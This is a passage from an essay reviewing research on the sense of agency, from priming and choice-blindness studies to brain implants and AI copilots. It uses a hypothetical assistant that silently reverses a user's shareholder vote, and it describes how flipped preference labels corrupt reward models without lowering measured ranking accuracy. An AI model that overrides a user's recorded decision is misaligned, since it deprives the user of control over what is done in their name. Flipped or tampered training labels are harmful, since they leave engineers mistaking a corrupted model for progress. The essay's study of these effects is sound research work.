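Part of the sense of agency seems to arise before people see the result of their action. In 2010 Wenke, Fleming and Haggard asked people to press a left or right key in response to an arrow. Just before the arrow appeared, the computer flashed another arrow too briefly to see consciously. This hidden arrow pointed either towards the key they then pressed or away from it. Each press made a colour appear, and participants rated how much control they felt over the different colours.

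When a hidden arrow agreed with their action, people responded faster and felt more control over the colour that followed. The arrow alone didn't reveal the colour, so it couldn't have increased their feeling of control by giving them a preview of the result. *From action intentions to action effects*, a review of this research, attributes the effect to fluency. When people select an action without internal conflict, they feel more in control of its results.

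In *Subliminal action priming modulates the perceived intensity of sensory action consequences*, Stenner, Bauer and colleagues (2014) found a similar influence on perception. Hidden cues that agreed with an action made its result seem less intense. Some researchers believe the brain weakens sensations caused by a person's own actions, and the finding is what one would expect if the same signals from the motor system contributed to both effects.

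Not every study has found that hidden cues change the feeling of control. *Modulation of Reaction Times and Sense of Agency via Subliminal Priming* reports no significant effect on agency ratings, either overall or when patients with functional movement disorders were compared to the other participants. The analysis included only 38 people, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Visible cues have less consistent effects. In *You should read this!* (2014), participants could press whichever of two buttons they liked. Hidden cues had the usual effect, but when the cue was visible, people felt *less* agency if they did what it suggested. Yet *Time for Action* cites an experiment in which visible arrows pointing towards the correct response increased people's sense of agency. The results may differ because the arrows helped people give a correct answer, whereas someone who is free to choose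 may feel that she is obeying a visible cue.

If that is right, Ruth would feel less responsible for a vote that the assistant openly recommended. A subtler influence, such as making one button slightly easier to reach, could leave her feeling more in control than before. The assistant would be steering her in both cases, so her feeling of control would be a poor guide to how much it had influenced her.

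### Weighing several clues at once

Cue integration is an attempt to combine these findings. The person has several clues to whether an act was theirs, including how easy it was to select, whether the movement went as predicted, whether they had thought of it beforehand and whether the result is what they wanted. Each clue is somewhat unreliable, so they give more weight to the more precise ones. In the standard version, precision is 1 divided by the variance, and for two clues the estimate is

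*A* = (*x*₁/σ₁² + *x*₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the values the clues suggest and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations.

Suppose 0 means "something else did this" and 100 means "I did this". Ruth's pointer jerks sideways as she clicks, but the confirmation shows the vote she wanted. The movement suggests a value of 10, with a standard deviation of 10. The confirmation suggests 90, but she only glances at it, so its standard deviation is 20. The precisions are 0.01 and 0.0025, which gives

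*A* = (10 × 0.01 + 90 × 0.0025) / 0.0125 = 26

and Ruth doubts a vote that is actually right. If she reads the confirmation carefully enough to bring its standard deviation down to 5, its precision rises to 0.04 and the estimate rises to 74.

This helps explain why neither of the older accounts covers every case. Braun, Debener and colleagues (2018), in *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, contrast the comparator model, in which the sense of agency comes mainly from predictions about movement, with Wegner's theory, in which those predictions play very little part. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a review of research on ageing and agency, concludes that both leave something out and that researchers need models that combine them. With cue integration, a person can rely on feedback from movement when it is clear and on inference when it isn't.

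That flexibility is also a weakness, because researchers who estimate the weights from the same ratings they want to explain can fit almost any result. The account makes a prediction only if they measure the precision of each clue independently of those ratings. Vogel and colleagues also note that critics in other areas of psychology doubt that people can routinely do such calculations.

The effect of one clue may also depend on another. In *priming of actions increases sense of control*, researchers varied both a hidden cue to act and whether the outcome was the one people expected. An unexpected outcome greatly reduced people's sense of agency if the hidden cue had conflicted with their action, but only slightly if the cue had agreed with it, making the choice go more smoothly.

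### The right face in the wrong place

Choice-blindness experiments usually change the result of a person's movement but not the movement itself. Vogel and colleagues changed the movement and the result, separately and together, to find out which people rely on more.

The 80 participants first practised moving a mouse cursor quickly and in a straight line. In each of 38 trials, they saw two faces for three seconds. Card backs then covered the faces, and participants dragged the cursor to the one they found more attractive. The face at that position reappeared for six seconds. Participants then chose one of six facial features as the reason for their choice, or a button labelled "I actually prefer the other face".

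On some trials the computer swapped the faces behind the cards. On others it took over the cursor a third of the way through the movement, predicted with 99.4% accuracy which face the person was aiming for, and sent the cursor to the other position. Sometimes it did both, so the cursor went to the wrong position but the face there was the one the person wanted. Each participant experienced each kind of interference twice.

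The table gives the share of trials in which people said they preferred the other face.

| | Shown the face they wanted | Shown the face they had turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor went where they aimed it | 1.6% | 23% |
| Cursor went to the other position | 59% | 73% |

People accepted 77% of the swapped faces when the cursor stayed on course, but only 27% when it visibly went off course. The most surprising result is that in 59% of the trials where the cursor went off course but the face was right, people rejected the face they had chosen seconds earlier.

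Comparing the rows and columns gives a rough idea of how much each error mattered. A cursor that went off course raised rejections by 50 to 57 percentage points, while a wrong face raised them by 14 to 21.

People were confident about these mistaken rejections, at around 6.4 on a seven-point scale. The researchers asked about confidence only after a rejection, so the experiment can't show whether people felt equally sure when they accepted a wrong face.

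When people saw the same pairs again, their odds of choosing the face they had originally wanted were about 2.6 times lower if they had mistakenly rejected it. Weak preferences may explain part of this, as they may with ordinary swaps.

The simplest explanation is that participants remembered a position instead of a face. Once the cards covered the pictures, a participant needed to remember only "the top one". If the cursor then landed on the bottom card, she could reasonably conclude that the face under it was the wrong one without looking at it carefully. Vogel and colleagues consider a similar rule of thumb and find their data suggestive but inconclusive.

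The table offers another rough test. If people added up independent evidence from the cursor and the face, a wrong face should have multiplied the odds of a rejection by about the same amount in both rows. It multiplied them by about 18 when the cursor had worked normally and by only 1.9 when it hadn't. Many people seem to have paid little attention to the face once the cursor had gone wrong, as a rule of thumb would predict. But averages from 80 people can hide a mixture of strategies, and the figure of 18 depends heavily on the very low rate of 1.6%.

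A more basic limitation is that the researchers didn't make the two errors equally noticeable. They paired fairly similar faces, but trained people to make the quick, straight movements that would make a diverted cursor stand out. With two very different faces and a slight drift in the cursor, the result might reverse. Vogel and colleagues propose varying how noticeable each error is. If people weigh the clues, a smaller deviation should count for less, whereas if they follow a rule, any deviation they notice should have its full effect.

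### Typists who took credit for the computer's corrections

Experiments on typing suggest otherwise. In a 2010 study by Logan and Crump that Vogel and colleagues describe, skilled typists copied single words while the computer secretly corrected some of their mistakes and added mistakes to words they had typed correctly. The typists relied on what the screen showed, taking credit for the corrections and blame for the added errors.

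Typists slowed down after mistakes they had really made, even when the computer had corrected them, but not after mistakes the computer had added. To the extent that typing speed can reveal what the motor system registered, this differed from what the typists reported. Logan and Crump concluded that an inner loop controls the keystrokes and an outer loop checks whether the right word has appeared. What people say about their own performance follows the outer loop.

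Other research supports this. In 1998 Fourneret and Jeannerod had people move a stylus towards a target with their hand out of sight, while a screen showed a distorted version of the path. People adjusted their movements to keep the line on course and seemed unaware of doing so. In 2014 Kumar and Srinivasan found that losing fine control over a movement reduced the sense of agency only when people also missed their goal.

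People can overlook a faulty movement when the result is good, but in the face experiment a faulty movement made them reject a good result. Vogel and colleagues attribute this difference to how clearly each task defined success. A typist copying a word knows what should appear on the screen and that checking it is part of the job. Someone choosing between two strangers' faces has only a preference formed in three seconds to judge the result by.

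Another difference may matter just as much. People always had control of the distorted line because they could correct it by moving their hands, but they could not bring the cursor back once the computer had diverted it.

At most, we can infer that people monitor how the act went more closely than whether the result matches their decision, unless the task gives them a clear standard for the result. None of these experiments establishes this directly, because none made errors in the act and errors in the result equally noticeable. But it fits the finding that people often accept swaps when the act itself seems normal.

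Ruth's vote is more like the face study than the typing study, because she made up her mind from a short summary and has no correct answer beside the digest to compare it with. She would very probably have protested if the pointer had jumped from "against" to "for" as she clicked, but the click was ordinary and the assistant changed her answer afterwards.

This would make complaints an even worse guide to how often the assistant gets things wrong. An update that made buttons jump about but recorded every vote correctly might produce many complaints, some from people insisting that the assistant had recorded the wrong answer, while a fault that reversed votes after smooth clicks might produce very few.

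### Whether conscious decisions cause anything

Wegner drew a much larger conclusion from this research. He argued that if people infer that their thoughts cause their actions, the feeling of willing an act isn't a direct perception of what causes it. In an article with Wheatley, he wrote that unconscious processes produce both the thought and the action. The article compared believing that the thought causes the action to believing that a rabbit really popped out of an empty hat.

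Wegner's evidence included cases where people felt responsible for what someone else did, and cases where people act without feeling that they are acting, as with Ouija boards or facilitated communication. Wegner and Wheatley also relied on Benjamin Libet's experiments on finger movements, in which brain activity began at least 550 milliseconds before the movement. People reported becoming aware of the intention to move about 350 to 400 milliseconds after that activity started.

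The philosophers Eddy Nahmias (2005), Alfred Mele and Tim Bayne have argued against the larger claim that conscious intentions never cause action. Their central objection is that mistakes about authorship don't establish this. Similarly, the fact that a stick looks bent in water doesn't show that people never see a stick's true shape. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, a philosophical review, notes that people take this work to threaten free will largely because it suggests that the experience of acting is "at times" illusory. Showing that it is always illusory would take a further argument.

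Wegner and Wheatley also argued that an unconscious process might produce both the intention and the act, so that the two go together without one causing the other. That is possible, but *I Spy* can't show that it happens in ordinary action, because the students' thoughts had no chance to cause the forced stops. To test it, researchers would have to change people's intentions while keeping everything else the same, then see whether they acted differently.

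Research on planning has found that people who decide in advance exactly when and where they will do something are more likely to do it. Mele has used this as evidence that conscious intentions make a difference. Wegner and Wheatley point out that someone who has decided to go when the light turns green may go automatically, without any feeling of will at that moment. Both points can be true, because the plan may cause the action even when the person doesn't feel that it did. But a defender of Wegner can answer that forming a plan also involves unconscious processes, which may be responsible for the effect.

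Libet's timings similarly don't rule out that conscious intentions help cause movements. Brain activity before an intention shows that the intention isn't the first cause, and few people who accept ordinary physical causation would expect it to be. The intention could still be a necessary step between that activity and the movement.

Wegner's best reply is that his argument doesn't require the feeling to be wrong every time. If the feeling always comes from an inference, it isn't proof of what caused the act, even when the inference is correct. He wrote cautiously in *The mind's best trick* that experiences of will "might not reflect direct perceptions of conscious thought causing action". He and Wheatley also allowed that the feeling can be a sign that the mind is causing an action, especially in people who interpret themselves well. His critics can accept all of this, because it makes the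 feeling fallible evidence, like most evidence, and leaves open whether the intention has any effect.

The experiments support this modest version much better than the larger one. Ruth can't use her feeling of having cast a vote to determine who cast it, whether or not her conscious decisions ever cause anything.

Even if Wegner's larger claim were true, Ruth's vote would still differ from the assistant's. Her press on "against" would have come from her own unconscious processes, shaped by what she knows about the company and what she thinks people should earn, while the recorded "for" did not come from those processes.

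## Movements and words started by someone or something else

Ruth's assistant changed her vote after she had acted. In other cases, the outside influence comes during the act, through a hand on the wrist, a current in the muscles or software that interprets brain signals. That could make authorship harder to judge, because the person is also acting and has to separate their own contribution from the outside influence.

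### Facilitated communication

Facilitated communication is a technique for people who cannot speak, many of them autistic. A facilitator steadies the person's hand while they type on a keyboard. Rosemary Crossley, a teacher, devised the method, and its instructions warn facilitators not to influence what the person writes. With this help, people who had never said a word seemed to produce sentences and long reports.

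Controlled tests of facilitated communication showed that the facilitators were writing most of the typed text. In *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) describe a 1993 experiment in which Wheeler and colleagues played separate questions to the facilitator and the client over headphones. The typed answers matched the questions the facilitator had heard. Other researchers showed clients an object while the facilitator was out of the room, and the clients couldn't describe it when they typed with the facilitator afterwards. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi report that successive research reviews found no support for the claim that the texts came from the clients.

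A few researchers disagree. Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021), in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, used accelerometers, which measure movement, to study a single case, but they concede that most controlled tests had failed. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* argues that disabled users add something of their own to the writing. But a client could contribute some of the movement or style to a message whose content came from the facilitator, so asking a question that only the client has heard is a much better test of who is answering.

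Hundreds of facilitators have said that the messages came from their clients, and Wegner and his co-authors thought it unlikely that so many people were lying. If the facilitators were sincere, they had written long, intelligent messages and credited them to somebody else, which is the reverse of choice blindness, where people accept as their own a choice they didn't make.

The title *Clever Hands* refers to Clever Hans, a horse that in 1904 seemed to answer questions by tapping his hoof. His trainer, Wilhelm von Osten, leaned forward when someone asked a question and straightened up when Hans had tapped enough times. Von Osten didn't know he was doing this, and kept denying it after investigators explained it to him.

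Wegner and colleagues asked why facilitators would put their own knowledge into the answers while trying not to, and why they would then credit the client with those answers.

In the first experiment, 64 Harvard students tried to answer yes-or-no questions at random. They still correctly answered 82% of easy questions, such as whether a triangle has three sides, compared with 54% of hard ones. In a second experiment, some students could win $50 for giving the most random answers. The prize didn't reduce the number of correct answers, but it made students overestimate how random their answers had been. Those who could win it guessed that they had got 52% right, but had got 64%. Students not offered the prize guessed 57% and had got 60%. Wanting to keep their knowledge out of their answers seems mainly to have made students believe they had succeeded.

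In the second part, each participant rested two fingers on a "yes" key and a "no" key, and a confederate posing as another student laid two fingers on top. The experimenter told the participant to sense which key this partner wanted to press. Both wore headphones, but only the participant's played the questions, so the partner couldn't have been answering them. Afterwards, participants marked on a line how much of the influence on the answers was their own and how much was their partner's.

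| Condition | Participants | Easy questions right | Influence credited to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers touching | 19 | 87% | 36% |
| Fingers touching, after a film supporting the technique | 66 with the next row | 82% in both groups together | 41% |
| Fingers touching, after a film debunking it | | | 24% |
| Fingers touching, repeated | 31 | 92% | 43% |
| No touching, only "empathising" | 39 | 94% | 32% |

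The partner in fact had no influence on the answers. Participants who had seen the supportive film were also more likely to report feeling the partner's finger move just before they responded. The films made no difference to how many questions participants got right, and in all three experiments the number of right answers was almost unrelated to how much influence a participant credited to the partner. So what people did and whom they credited for it seem to depend on different things.

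The high scores on easy questions are weaker evidence than they look. Participants had to guess which key their partner, another student, wanted to press, and they could reasonably assume that the partner knew how many sides a triangle has. In the first of these experiments, participants who assumed most strongly that the partner knew the answers also got the most right. This suggests that many were guessing what the partner would answer, not unintentionally revealing knowledge they were trying to withhold. Scores stayed just as high when the experimenter said that the partner would hear the questions only subliminally, but participants in that group still mostly assumed that the partner knew the answers.

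The shares credited to the partner should also be read with caution. Participants couldn't mark less than zero, so any uncertainty pushes the average up, and the experimenter had told them that they might be picking up something they weren't aware of. On average they credited themselves with more than half, so their belief in the partner's contribution was much weaker than the conviction of a practising facilitator, who has spent months with a client and badly wants the method to work.

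If Ruth's assistant writes in her name, it acts as the facilitator and she is in the client's position. Families believed the client was writing because the client's finger was on the key, and people who receive Ruth's messages have only her name at the bottom as evidence that she wrote them. Ruth can at least object, while most of these clients had no independent way to do so.

### A scanner that couldn't read minds

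If belief can lead people to think that a partner supplied the answer, it might also lead them to think that a machine supplied a thought. Jay Olson and colleagues tested this in *Simulated thought insertion* (2016), using a fake brain scanner and magic tricks. They told 60 people that the machine could read and influence thoughts, then had them lie inside it and choose arbitrary numbers. In one task, the scanner appeared to guess the number a person had chosen. In the other, it appeared to have put the number in the person's mind.

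The scanner did nothing in either case, and participants chose every number themselves. Yet they felt less control over their choices, and took longer to make them, when they believed the scanner was influencing them. A second experiment had the same result. Some participants described an unknown source directing them towards particular numbers.

An arbitrary number is among the easiest thoughts to disown, since nobody has reasons for preferring 47 to 62. Ruth has reasons for opposing the pay plan, so it would be harder to persuade her that the opinion came from elsewhere. Still, if people who know that an assistant shapes their choices begin to doubt the ones they made themselves, telling them about its influence has a drawback, because they might reject their own decisions along with the assistant's.

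### A pointer that helps

Shared control is simpler to study with a mouse pointer, because researchers can increase the computer's help gradually. In a 2012 experiment by Coyle and colleagues, 24 people moved a pointer to whichever of two targets they liked. Software pulled the pointer towards the nearer target, so the computer had to work out the person's choice before it could help. *Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019) cites the experiment among the evidence that computer assistance affects agency.

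The experimenters measured people's sense of agency by having them estimate a delay, rather than by asking whether they felt in control. When the pointer reached the target, a beep sounded 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds later. People usually judge such a delay to be shorter when they caused the sound by a voluntary action, an effect called intentional binding. By this measure, people's sense of agency persisted with some assistance but fell once the assistance passed a certain level. At the strongest setting, the pointer carried on to the target even if the person had stopped moving the mouse. In pilot tests, many people didn't notice the differences between the weaker settings.

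So people can apparently receive a fair amount of help without feeling less responsible for the result. But the measure is indirect, because someone's estimate of a delay could change if the pointer moved faster or if they were paying less attention, and they might give a short estimate while knowing that the computer had helped. The software also usually pulled the pointer where the person was already heading. This is like helping Ruth reach the button she wants, not substituting another, so the experiment can't show how she would feel if the software pulled her towards the other button.

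### Muscles that move first

Electrical muscle stimulation goes further by making the body move. Electrodes on the skin pass a current into a muscle, which contracts whether or not the person wants it to. Kasahara and colleagues wanted to use it to speed up people's reactions without making them feel that they had lost control of their movements.

In the first of two studies, 12 people tapped a touchscreen with their ring finger as soon as a target appeared. On each of 50 trials, the stimulator also made the finger tap, at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after it. Vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling of the current. Participants rated each tap right after it happened, from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

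The average rating was 1.25 when the current came almost exactly when the target appeared. It was 6.81 when the current came about 300 milliseconds later, close to when people would have tapped anyway, but they gained no speed. Taps between 0 and 80 milliseconds faster than a person's usual reaction had an average rating of 5.13, and taps about 160 milliseconds faster averaged 1.89.

Kasahara and colleagues fitted a curve to these ratings. With agency *A* rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *g* as the number of milliseconds gained, it amounts to

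*A* = 1 / (1 + exp[0.017(*g* − 77.6)])

which gives about 0.79 for no gain, 0.49 for a gain of 80 milliseconds and 0.20 for 160. They chose 80 milliseconds as the best compromise. For someone who normally reacts in 280 milliseconds, and with 40 milliseconds between the command and the tap, the current has to start 280 − 80 − 40 = 160 milliseconds after the target appears.

At 80 milliseconds, roughly the midpoint of the curve, half the feeling of agency has gone, although the paper's subtitle describes faster reactions "without compromising agency". The average also combines different responses. On some trials people gave the full 7 to taps that the machine had made for them, and on others they knew at once that the machine had made the tap. Eight of the 12 participants commented that they hadn't noticed the stimulation or still believed they had moved the finger themselves.

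The second study compared four situations in 12 new people. When participants relaxed and let the current move the finger, at the same 160 milliseconds, they rated their agency at 1.1. When they were also trying to tap, the rating was significantly higher, although the taps came no sooner. The machine was therefore producing the movement in both cases, but in the second the person had been about to make it. Ratings in that case were still lower than the average of 6.4 when people tapped unaided and felt only a harmless tingle.

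Participants in this second group also reacted faster than the timing was designed for. Their reaction time before the study began averaged 229 milliseconds, so a tap at about 200 milliseconds would have come only about 30 milliseconds before a typical participant's own. That may be part of the reason they felt responsible for the tap.

Kasahara and colleagues deliberately built in the limitation that is important for Ruth. The person had one target and one thing to do, so the machine couldn't get their decision wrong and only carried it out early.

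### When the machine moves the wrong way

Tajima, Nishida and colleagues (2021) added a choice in *Whose touch is this?*. Participants answered two-option questions by tapping with the left or right hand, in a version of the Stroop task, which is designed to cause mistakes. The stimulator could make either hand tap slightly before or after the person's own response. It could therefore match a right answer, save someone from a wrong one, or force a mistake on someone who knew the answer.

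When the person and the machine gave the same answer, people were more likely to claim the tap as their own if the answer was right. They credited the tap to whichever had been faster if the answers differed. People often claim successes and disown failures in ordinary life. In a coupled system, this would mean that users count the machine's good guesses as their own and remember mainly its bad ones, as interference.

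Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Myo Action*, showed the conflict more clearly. Their 12 participants pressed a sensor when a green light came on and kept still when a red one did. One device delivered the current at a fixed time, on average 179 milliseconds after the light, whichever colour it was. The other delivered it after detecting electrical activity in the participant's own muscle. That activity begins before the finger visibly moves. Because a current can finish the contraction faster than the person would, the device could speed up a movement the person had already started. In a simpler task without decisions, it sped up the movement by about 23 milliseconds.

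After the trials with red and green lights, participants rated how far they had been in control, from 1 to 7.

| | Green light, meant to press | Red light, meant to keep still |
|---|---|---|
| Current at a fixed time | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Current triggered by the person's own muscle | 5.3 | 6.1 |

With the fixed timing, people could rarely resist the current. They responded correctly on only 50.4% of trials, about what they would have scored by pressing every time. But they didn't think they had wanted to press. It seems very hard for people to mistake a movement for their own when they have just decided against it and are trying to keep their hand still.

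The rating of 3.5 is more surprising, because in that case the machine did what the person wanted. It made participants only about 26 milliseconds faster than in practice, and Kasahara and colleagues' curve would predict a rating of around 5.2 for a gain that small. The comparison is rough, because the two studies asked different people slightly different questions. The rating was probably low because participants had learned what the device was like. It had pressed against their will on half the trials, and six of them said they became confused about whether they or the machine had started a movement. Three said they stopped engaging with the task because the device would fire regardless.

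This kind of suspicion depends on frequent, obvious errors, which Ruth's assistant doesn't make.

The muscle-triggered device is better designed for preserving decisions, because it can't start until the person has. But participants responded correctly on only 89.2% of trials with it, partly because it sometimes detected muscle activity when they had meant to keep still. It also protects only the decision to move. If a person's muscles are already carrying out the wrong decision, the device will speed up that movement.

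### A magnetic pulse and a free choice

All of these devices act after the person has begun to choose, or in spite of the choice. It would be more unsettling if someone could alter the choice itself by stimulating the brain, while the person still felt free. Discussions of free will often cite an experiment that seems to have done this.

In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that induces a current in the brain tissue below it. In *Focal transcranial magnetic stimulation and response bias in a forced-choice task* (1992), Brasil-Neto, Pascual-Leone and colleagues told people to wait for the click of the coil, then choose whether to extend their left or right index finger. When people responded within 200 milliseconds of a pulse over the motor cortex, which controls movement, they more often moved the hand opposite the stimulated side.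 Slower responses showed no bias, and neither did responses to stimulation further forward in the brain. The researchers reported that participants were unaware of the bias, and concluded that it is possible to influence the preparation of a movement "without disrupting the conscious perception of volition".

Sohn, Kaelin-Lang and Hallett (2003), in *The effect of transcranial magnetic stimulation on movement selection*, could not repeat the result, although Hallett had worked on the original experiment. They point out that the earlier experimenters moved the coil to each position before the pulse, so participants knew which side would be stimulated and might have chosen accordingly. The fast responses on which the original result depended made up only 7% of the trials over the motor cortex and under 2% elsewhere, and the original researchers had picked the 200-millisecond cutoff after the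 fact.

An earlier experiment, by Ammon and Gandevia in 1990, also found that participants preferred one hand, depending on the direction of the current. They couldn't have guessed that direction in advance. But some took two to five seconds to respond, which is a long time for a single pulse to keep having a direct effect, and left-handed people showed the opposite preference.

Sohn and colleagues fixed two coils in place, one over each side of the motor cortex, and fired them in random order. On half the trials the active coil was at least five centimetres from the head, so participants heard the click but got no stimulation. In the closest match to the 1992 experiment, six people chose the hand opposite the coil on 45% of stimulated trials and 47% of dummy trials. Among responses within 200 milliseconds, the figure was 45% for both stimulated trials (53 of 119) and dummy trials (62 of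 137). Stronger pulses made no difference. With a large round coil like the one used in 1990, participants showed no sign of bias beyond a general preference for the right hand.

Sohn and colleagues had so few fast responses that they could have missed a shift of about ten percentage points. But they did show that a single pulse doesn't reliably control which hand people choose, and the 1992 experiment is weak evidence for the claim that it does.

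Even if the original bias was real, participants' reported failure to notice it means less than it seems to. Suppose a pulse raises someone's chance of moving the right hand from 50% to 65%. On most trials she moves the hand she would have moved anyway, and the bias is visible only in a count across dozens of trials. She could miss that pattern without having a false experience of any single trial, because the pulse would influence her choice rather than replace it.

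### Implants and software that infers the goal

A person using a brain-computer interface may have no body movement by which to judge their action. Electrodes record brain activity, and software called a decoder translates it into a command for a pointer, a robotic arm or a speech synthesiser. The person learns which command the decoder produced by seeing or feeling the result.

In *Sense of agency for intracortical brain–machine interfaces* (2022), Serino and colleagues studied a man who was paralysed in all four limbs and had electrodes in the part of his brain that controls movement. When he tried to move his hand, the interface decoded the attempt and gave him feedback, and the researchers varied whether the feedback matched the decoded command. His sense of agency depended on whether the two matched. The same brain area carried signals related to his sense of agency, and these signals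 affected how well he could operate the interface.

This is encouraging, though the evidence comes from only one person. It means a user can lose the feeling of control when the machine does something he didn't attempt, even with no normal connection between his brain and his hand. However, these were simple hand movements, which are far easier to check against an intention than the result of a decision is.

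Engineers are now adding AI copilots to these interfaces to infer what the user is trying to do. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee and colleagues (2025) worked with brain signals recorded from outside the skull, which are weak and noisy. Their copilots combined the decoded signal with information about the task. With a copilot, a participant with paralysis hit targets on a screen at 3.9 times the previous rate. He could also direct a robotic arm to move blocks to new places, which he couldn't do without the copilot.

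For someone who can't otherwise pick up a block, that is an enormous gain, and any worry about authorship has to be weighed against it. But the experimenters assigned the goals, so they could tell whether the copilot had inferred the right one. At home only the user knows the goal, so no one else can measure how often the copilot gets it right without repeatedly asking the user.

Speech decoders commonly use a language model to fill in a noisy signal, so their mistakes tend toward the words people usually say. Suppose Ruth has a speech implant and tries to say "against". The signal alone makes "against" three times as likely as "for". But the language model makes "for" five times as likely as "against", based on how people usually answer this sort of question. Multiplying the two gives odds of 3 to 5 between "against" and "for", so the decoder outputs "for".

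A stronger signal, favouring "against" by ten to one, would turn the odds to 10 to 5 in favour of what she meant. Until then, the errors systematically turn unusual answers into usual ones. Somebody who holds the common opinion will therefore find the decoder excellent, while a dissenter will be misquoted as saying something that sounds reasonable.

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive Neuralink's implant, has ALS, which has left him unable to speak or move. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that he had begun using Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, to draft replies to what people said to him. He picks a reply with his implant, and a synthetic copy of his old voice reads it aloud. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith chose Grok's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots.

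Smith chose a reply he liked from several in front of him, and nobody swapped it for another. He also knows where the joke came from, but the friend who hears it in Smith's voice may not. After a year of such conversations, Smith himself could find it harder to say which jokes were his. Typing a full reply with the implant also takes him much longer than picking one.

But patients don't always respond well to such devices. In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tried an implant that monitored their brain activity and advised them about coming seizures. Some felt more in control and more themselves. Others described severe distress, a loss of control and a break with the person they had been.

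The implant only gave advice, which its users were free to ignore, yet it could still leave a person distressed and feeling that the decision was no longer theirs. Six volunteers are too few to show how common either reaction is, and living with epilepsy and brain surgery would be enough to change how anyone feels about themselves. Their reactions are still evidence against the idea that people will simply accept whatever a device contributes as their own. But these patients knew about the implant and thought about it every day, whereas Ruth installed her assistant to save time buying dishwasher tablets and has no such feeling about it.

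## Choices and texts that an AI supplied or altered

Most people who rely on an AI for their decisions do so without an implant, by asking a chatbot for advice, accepting a phrase it suggests, or approving a letter it has written. Researchers have studied all of these, but few experiments include a swap. More often, the AI steers someone who hasn't decided yet, or people knowingly use its words and later forget where the words came from. Ruth could detect a swap from a log of her button presses, but the log wouldn't help her if the assistant had changed her mind before she pressed anything.

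### Annotators who defended the answer they had rejected

The experiment most like the original card trick involved a job that helps to train chatbots. In a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, companies show annotators two AI answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the chatbot towards the kind of answer the annotators prefer.

In the preprint *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 annotators from a website that pays people to take part in research. Each annotator chose the better answer in 20 pairs. After ten of these choices, they saw a new page with only one answer, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and were asked to explain the choice in writing. Four of the ten pages showed the answer the annotator had rejected.

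Annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Nine of those 39 described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end, so some of them may have noticed and said nothing.

Wu then sorted the written reasons by which of the two answers they drew on.

| Basis of the written reason | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the annotator objected | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
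| The answer on the screen | 42 (21%) | Praise for a clear list of steps, which only this answer contained |
| The answer they had chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus's aims, which only the chosen answer contained |
| Neither in particular | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

About a fifth of the swaps produced a clear confabulation. In one case, the prompt asked why people call Lucifer the morning star, and the annotator chose an answer about Venus looking like a bright star at dawn. The next page swapped in the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet. The annotator praised it as "specific and accurate".

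Wu interprets the 69 reasons that fit the original choice as a sign of implicit detection. A more ordinary explanation is that these annotators detected nothing because, like many of the pension investors, they explained their choice from memory without comparing it with what was on the screen.

The 9% is probably lower than it would be for choices people cared about. The annotators agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so many of their preferences must have been weak or careless. They also saw only one answer on the second page, whereas professional annotation sites often keep both in view. An AI had written the answers, but Wu's software made the swap, so the experiment can show how people check AI text but not what an AI would do with their choices.

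### What wrong labels do to the next model

Ruth's wrong vote could affect other people too if the company behind her assistant trains the next version on its customers' records. Wu also tested how much damage wrong records do.

Annotators' choices are the training material for a reward model, which is a program that gives every answer a score. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the training assumes that the probability of a person preferring A is

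*P* = 1 / (1 + exp[−(*a* − *b*)])

Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B. A reward model fitted to their choices would score A about 2.2 higher than B. If a software fault flips one label in six at random, A wins only about 77% of the recorded comparisons, and the gap shrinks by nearly half, to about 1.2. The model still ranks A above B, so testing only its rankings would not reveal the fault.

Wu found this pattern after flipping labels in a set of 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had published. The average gap halved at about 16% wrong labels for a model with 86 million parameters and at about 33% for one with 2 billion. Yet the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% wrong labels and by 4.5 with 30%.

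Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. With half the labels wrong, this worked no better than picking at random, because such labels contain no information about what people prefer. But the corrupted model still gave its picks higher scores as the number of answers grew, which an engineer could easily mistake for progress.

Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu flipped the 30% of labels that were the closest calls, the small model changed its preference on 40% of the test pairs, compared with 23% when the clearest 30% were flipped. People seem most likely to miss a swap when their preference is weak, so the swaps they miss may be the ones that do the most harm.

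The low detection rate in Wu's experiment suggests that asking annotators for their reasons wouldn't reliably expose a fault in the records. It doesn't mean that 91% of annotators' labels are wrong. The swap came after the choice, so a company that stored the first click would have the right label. Labels could be wrong because of a software error or tampering, or because annotators would choose differently on another day, but Wu didn't measure how often any of these happens.

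### A letter that did something else

Wu's annotators did not need their answers after explaining them. Another recent preprint describes a situation more like Ruth's vote, because people told an assistant what they had decided and it prepared to do something different.

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) asked 360 people in the United States to imagine they had invested $10,000 in a startup. Each worked on a letter urging others to invest, helped by an AI assistant whose lines Yang had scripted. Later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All participants then chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to draft a letter cancelling their investment.

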